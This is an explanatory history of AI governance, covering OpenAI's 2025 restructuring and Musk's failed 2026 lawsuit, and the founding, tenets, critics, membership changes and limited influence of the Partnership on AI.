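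In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit, which let investors earn a limited return. Microsoft invested that year and put in a further $10 billion in 2023. Musk's lawyers later argued that the second investment had led OpenAI to remove the limit. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a larger restructuring that made the business OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has partial control of the business, according to Wikipedia's *OpenAI*. It owns about a quarter of the business, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

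### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed the case in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men from their posts and award up to $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). Musk still testified that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit partly because of concern about safety. Under questioning, he agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk", including at xAI, the competitor he founded in 2023.

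The case depended on a three-year time limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so his claims had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

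Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, called it substantive and told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt was partly right, because the jurors had to choose between two accounts of when Musk's claims arose, but he overstated what they decided. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that they answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached one.

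Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on an appeal, and the structure of October 2025 remains in place. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared the restructuring to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. The comparison fits the change in control better than the money, since the foundation's quarter of OpenAI would be worth more than $200 billion on paper at the $852 billion valuation given in PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026).

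## The industry talks of 2016 and the Partnership on AI

On 1 September 2016, in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, Markoff revealed that Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, were planning an organisation to set ethical standards for AI. He reported that the companies' researchers had been meeting to discuss AI's effects on jobs, transport and warfare. Markoff thought these more pressing than the threats in science fiction, and wrote that for the next decade or two people were more likely to worry about robots taking their jobs or bumping into them on the highway.

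Markoff's main sources were four people who were helping to create the group and were not authorized to discuss it publicly. They told him the group was meant to ensure that AI research benefited people and did not hurt them. A memorandum circulating among the companies gave a tentative launch date in mid-September. The companies had not yet settled the group's name or what it would do. A person involved in the negotiations said Google DeepMind had asked to take part separately from the rest of Alphabet, which was also unresolved.

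The launch came on 28 September, about two weeks later than planned, and DeepMind got some of what it wanted. The founders' press release, reposted by TelecomTV as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), lists "DeepMind/Google" as a single member. But each had its own representative among the group's leaders, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016). Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind was co-chair with Horvitz, and Greg Corrado represented Google. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that DeepMind had worked "with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft", which makes six founders when DeepMind and Google are counted separately.

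Markoff was therefore well informed, but his anonymous sources all came from the companies' side or had heard about the plan from its organisers. Newspapers usually grant anonymity to people who risk something by talking, but four insiders used it to say that their employers meant well. None of the three people the article quotes by name criticised the companies. They were Peter Stone, who chaired the Stanford panel; an IBM manager; and Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab.

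Markoff wrote that the companies wanted "a framework for a self-policing organization" partly because people in the industry worried that regulators would step in. It was not clear how the self-policing would work. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, told him that government had a role but that policies often lag behind technologies. As a precedent for cooperation, Markoff mentioned that technology companies had agreed in the 1990s on a standard way to encrypt online purchases. The comparison is weak because companies would have lost customers by ignoring the encryption standard but may well gain some by ignoring an ethical one.

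Ito appears in the article because Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI donor, was discussing a separate project with the Media Lab on the social and economic effects of AI. Markoff disclosed that Ito sat on the board of The New York Times Company. Ito had been on the board since 2012, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Director of MIT Media Lab resigns after outcry*. PBS's *Director of MIT's Media Lab steps down over Epstein ties* reported that he left the board in September 2019, after The New Yorker described how the lab had concealed its relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

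### The Global Network Initiative as a model

Someone the organisers had briefed told Markoff that the new group was being modelled on the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on free expression and privacy. In the 2000s, according to MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* (2017), critics accused large technology companies of complicity in violations of both rights in China and elsewhere. The scandal led to two years of negotiations, and GNI launched in October 2008. Its members are companies, investors, academics and civil society organisations such as human rights groups. Company and non-company members hold equal numbers of board seats, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

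The Global Network Initiative's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework* explains how GNI checks whether its member companies keep their promises. A company reports on itself after its first year. Every two to three years after that, an independent assessor examines its procedures and how it handled particular cases. The board reads the assessor's report and decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles and is improving. If the assessor finds a problem, the company has to draw up a plan and timetable to correct it. The board can put a company that still falls short under special review for 120 days or longer. GNI then publishes the board's decision on each company.

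The procedure lets a company withhold trade secrets and legally privileged material, though GNI expects the assessor to note where this limited the assessment. Its "good faith" test is also easier to meet than a fixed rule. Even so, a group that followed this model could have found out what its members were doing.

### The launch and the eight tenets

Markoff reported the launch of the Partnership on AI in a Times story headlined "Protecting Humans and Jobs From Robots Is 5 Tech Giants' Goal". Four weeks after he had written about a self-policing organisation, the founders said the Partnership would not enforce anything. Guruduth Banavar of IBM acknowledged that it could not stop rogue uses of AI. The NPR story that quoted him, WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence*, described the Partnership's purpose as in effect advisory.

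The founders had adopted GNI's evenly divided board but left out its assessments. They also promised not to lobby governments, which GNI does openly. It is unclear whether during September the companies dropped the idea of policing themselves, or whether Markoff's sources had made the plan sound firmer than it was.

The founders published eight principles, the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, rather than rules. They promised to spread the benefits of AI to as many people as possible, to inform the public and listen to it, and to keep research and discussion of AI's effects open. They wrote that AI researchers should be accountable to a broad range of people, and that businesses in other fields should have a say about problems specific to them. The last two tenets call for AI systems to be built so that people can understand how they work, and for cooperation and trust among AI scientists.

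The sixth tenet is the longest and most specific. Under it, members would protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone AI might affect, keep researchers socially responsible, and make sure AI is reliable and "operates within secure constraints". They would also oppose uses of AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights".

That last clause comes closest to covering weapons, which the tenets never mention. No treaty in 2016 specifically banned autonomous weapons, so a member could have built one and argued that it broke no convention. The tenets include a commitment to research and dialogue on AI's economic implications, but they do not mention jobs, even though jobs were in the Times headline and among the subjects the companies' researchers had been discussing.

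Horvitz told Xconomy that during the drafting of the tenets he had felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but sensed that lawyers at other companies were reviewing what the words would mean for business. He said he did not think anybody felt the final wording was a compromise, which is plausible because the tenets are so general.

### Cathy O'Neil's objection

Two days after Markoff's first article, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil attacked the plan in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, on her blog mathbabe. She was enraged by the sentence in which four unnamed people said that the companies wanted AI to benefit people and not hurt them. She objected that the public had no way of knowing how these insiders thought about benefit and harm, "about who gets harmed and how you measure that", and she wanted an open, public discussion. One of her readers quoted Adam Smith's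 remark that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. Another called the article's reassurances a whitewash.

At the launch, the founders announced arrangements that addressed some of this. The Partnership would publish its research under an open licence. Its board would have ten seats, one for each of the five companies and five for academics and nonprofits, according to Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*. This gave the outsiders a real share of power, but neither side could outvote the other, and the companies were paying for the organisation.

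The outsiders also arrived after the companies had written the tenets. When the tenets came out, the press release was still inviting academics and nonprofits to join the board. The tenets use the words "benefit" and "harm" without defining them or assigning anyone to measure them, so O'Neil's main question remained unanswered. Open publication helped less than it might have because the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

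The promise not to lobby did not answer O'Neil, and it was soon called into question. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement to California's Judicial Council about a bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk assessment software, which estimates, for instance, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime before trial. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," the staff wrote, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Its author, Rodrigo Ochigame, had worked in Ito's group at the Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. Ochigame conceded that the effort might not legally count as lobbying.

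Ochigame and several colleagues thought that courts should not use the software, but the draft statement listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. After they objected, the staff added that many experts believed nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame was hardly neutral, having urged Ito to leave the Partnership and volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons. But Ito made the same complaint in a private message to a hedge fund manager, writing that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say". He told his staff that Suleyman had meant the group to be more than "white washing", the charge O'Neil's reader had made in 2016.

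The critics inside the Partnership may have had more effect than Ochigame acknowledged, since VentureBeat later listed opposition to pretrial risk assessment among its positions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Partnership has also recommended visa policies that would make it easier for AI researchers to move between countries. It presented these policies as a matter of diversity, but they would also help its corporate members hire.

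### Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Cambridge

On 2 November 2016, a month before he retired, Markoff (2016) reported in "New Research Center to Explore Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" that Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh was to announce a centre for the ethics of AI that day, with a $10 million gift from the law firm K&L Gates. The money would initially pay for two faculty posts, three graduate student posts and a conference every two years. Subra Suresh, the university's president, told Markoff that technology was "far ahead of society's ability to restrain it".

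Markoff added his own reporting to the university's news. He mentioned a sore point: 40 of Carnegie Mellon's staff had left the year before for Uber's new self-driving car laboratory. He also reported Suresh's doubts about the industry's claims. Suresh did not expect self-driving cars to be in widespread use within three years, and he was right.

Two other university centres of the period focused more on what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people. One of them, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, opened on 30 August 2016, two days before Markoff's article about the companies. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, led it with a grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016). Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, was a collaborator.

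The Berkeley centre was to work on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people really want. Programmers find this hard to write down, so Russell proposed that the machine learn it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goals from what the person does. Russell and his colleagues had just published a cooperative version, in which the machine tries to serve those goals while still uncertain what they are.

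The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had received its £10 million grant in December 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that long-term safety was "at its core", though the centre would also study nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. Russell ran its Berkeley branch and Nick Bostrom ran its Oxford branch. Stephen Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016 and said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity (University of Cambridge, 2016, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*).

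Neither Markoff nor anyone else at the Times appears to have reported either opening, though other news organisations did. The Los Angeles Times covered Berkeley's in Khan (2016), *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, and AFP covered Cambridge's in Guihaire (2016), *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*. Markoff may have mentioned Berkeley's centre in passing in his Carnegie Mellon story, because a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, *New Research Center to Explore Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), points to that story. K&L Gates reprinted an adapted version that does not mention the centre, but the original might have.

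Carnegie Mellon may have told Markoff its news in advance, which would explain the difference, as his story ran before the announcement. Money does not explain it, since the Cambridge grant was larger than Carnegie Mellon's gift. In October 2019 the Times did run a piece on the subject by Russell himself, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) excerpted. He wrote that the problem was machines that can look further ahead than humans while pursuing the objectives humans have given them, not a robot that comes to hate people.

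### Who joined the Partnership and who left

Apple joined the Partnership in January 2017, and by October 2018 there were 70 members, according to WARC. That month the Partnership announced its first Chinese member company, the search firm Baidu (Partnership on AI, 2018). Baidu had left by June 2020, as relations between the United States and China worsened. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated from the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million that each of its 23 for-profit members paid a low to mid six-figure sum.

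By October 2020, more than half of the Partnership's members were nonprofits of some kind. One of them, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned in protest on 13 October after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would support one. Amazon and Microsoft, both founders of the Partnership, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition.

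When Access Now joined the Partnership, it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", according to its *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. But the founders had said in 2016 that the group would not enforce anything. Access Now's complaint that companies did not consult civil society systematically is harder to dismiss, because the Partnership's tenets included a commitment to listen to outsiders.

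Three other human rights groups that were members in 2020, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, are also missing from the list of partners in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. The list still includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the Berkeley and Cambridge centres, Apple, OpenAI and all the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind now listed separately. Anthropic, another large AI developer, is not on it.

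### Effects on the companies' conduct

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director in 2020, answered Access Now in an interview with VentureBeat. She said the organisation had been running programmes for only two years and that its corporate members had begun to make "incremental choices" because of it. Her examples included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She said its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name all the companies that had taken part.

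Joining a contest is a modest change. Amazon and Microsoft made a larger one that June, when they temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police during the largest protests in US history. The Partnership probably deserves little of the credit, because it had published an educational guide to the technology without taking a position on its use.

Better evidence came in March 2025, when the Partnership announced case studies of its framework for the responsible use of synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered (Partnership on AI, 2025). They describe how Google and two nonprofits, Meedan and Code for Africa, were applying the framework. The case studies suggest that at least one founder, Google, has used the Partnership's advice in its work. But the Partnership published them about its own partners, and they are no substitute for GNI's independent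 assessments. They also cannot show what Google would have done without the framework.

The Partnership on AI had grown to more than 140 organisations in 17 countries when it announced ten new partners in 2025, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute and Concordia AI, which has an office in Beijing. That year it published three reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and continued to work on labour, media and government policy. It also set up a steering committee for Europe and another for businesses that use AI.

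In its tenth year, the Partnership gained new leaders from outside the founding companies. Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland as board chair, according to Partnership on AI. The organization reported that IBM and Google DeepMind had each filled a board seat the year before. In May 2026 it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, for work on transparency and accountability (Partnership on AI, 2026). As of December 2026, companies, researchers and campaigners still meet through the Partnership to draft advice, which the companies remain free to ignore.
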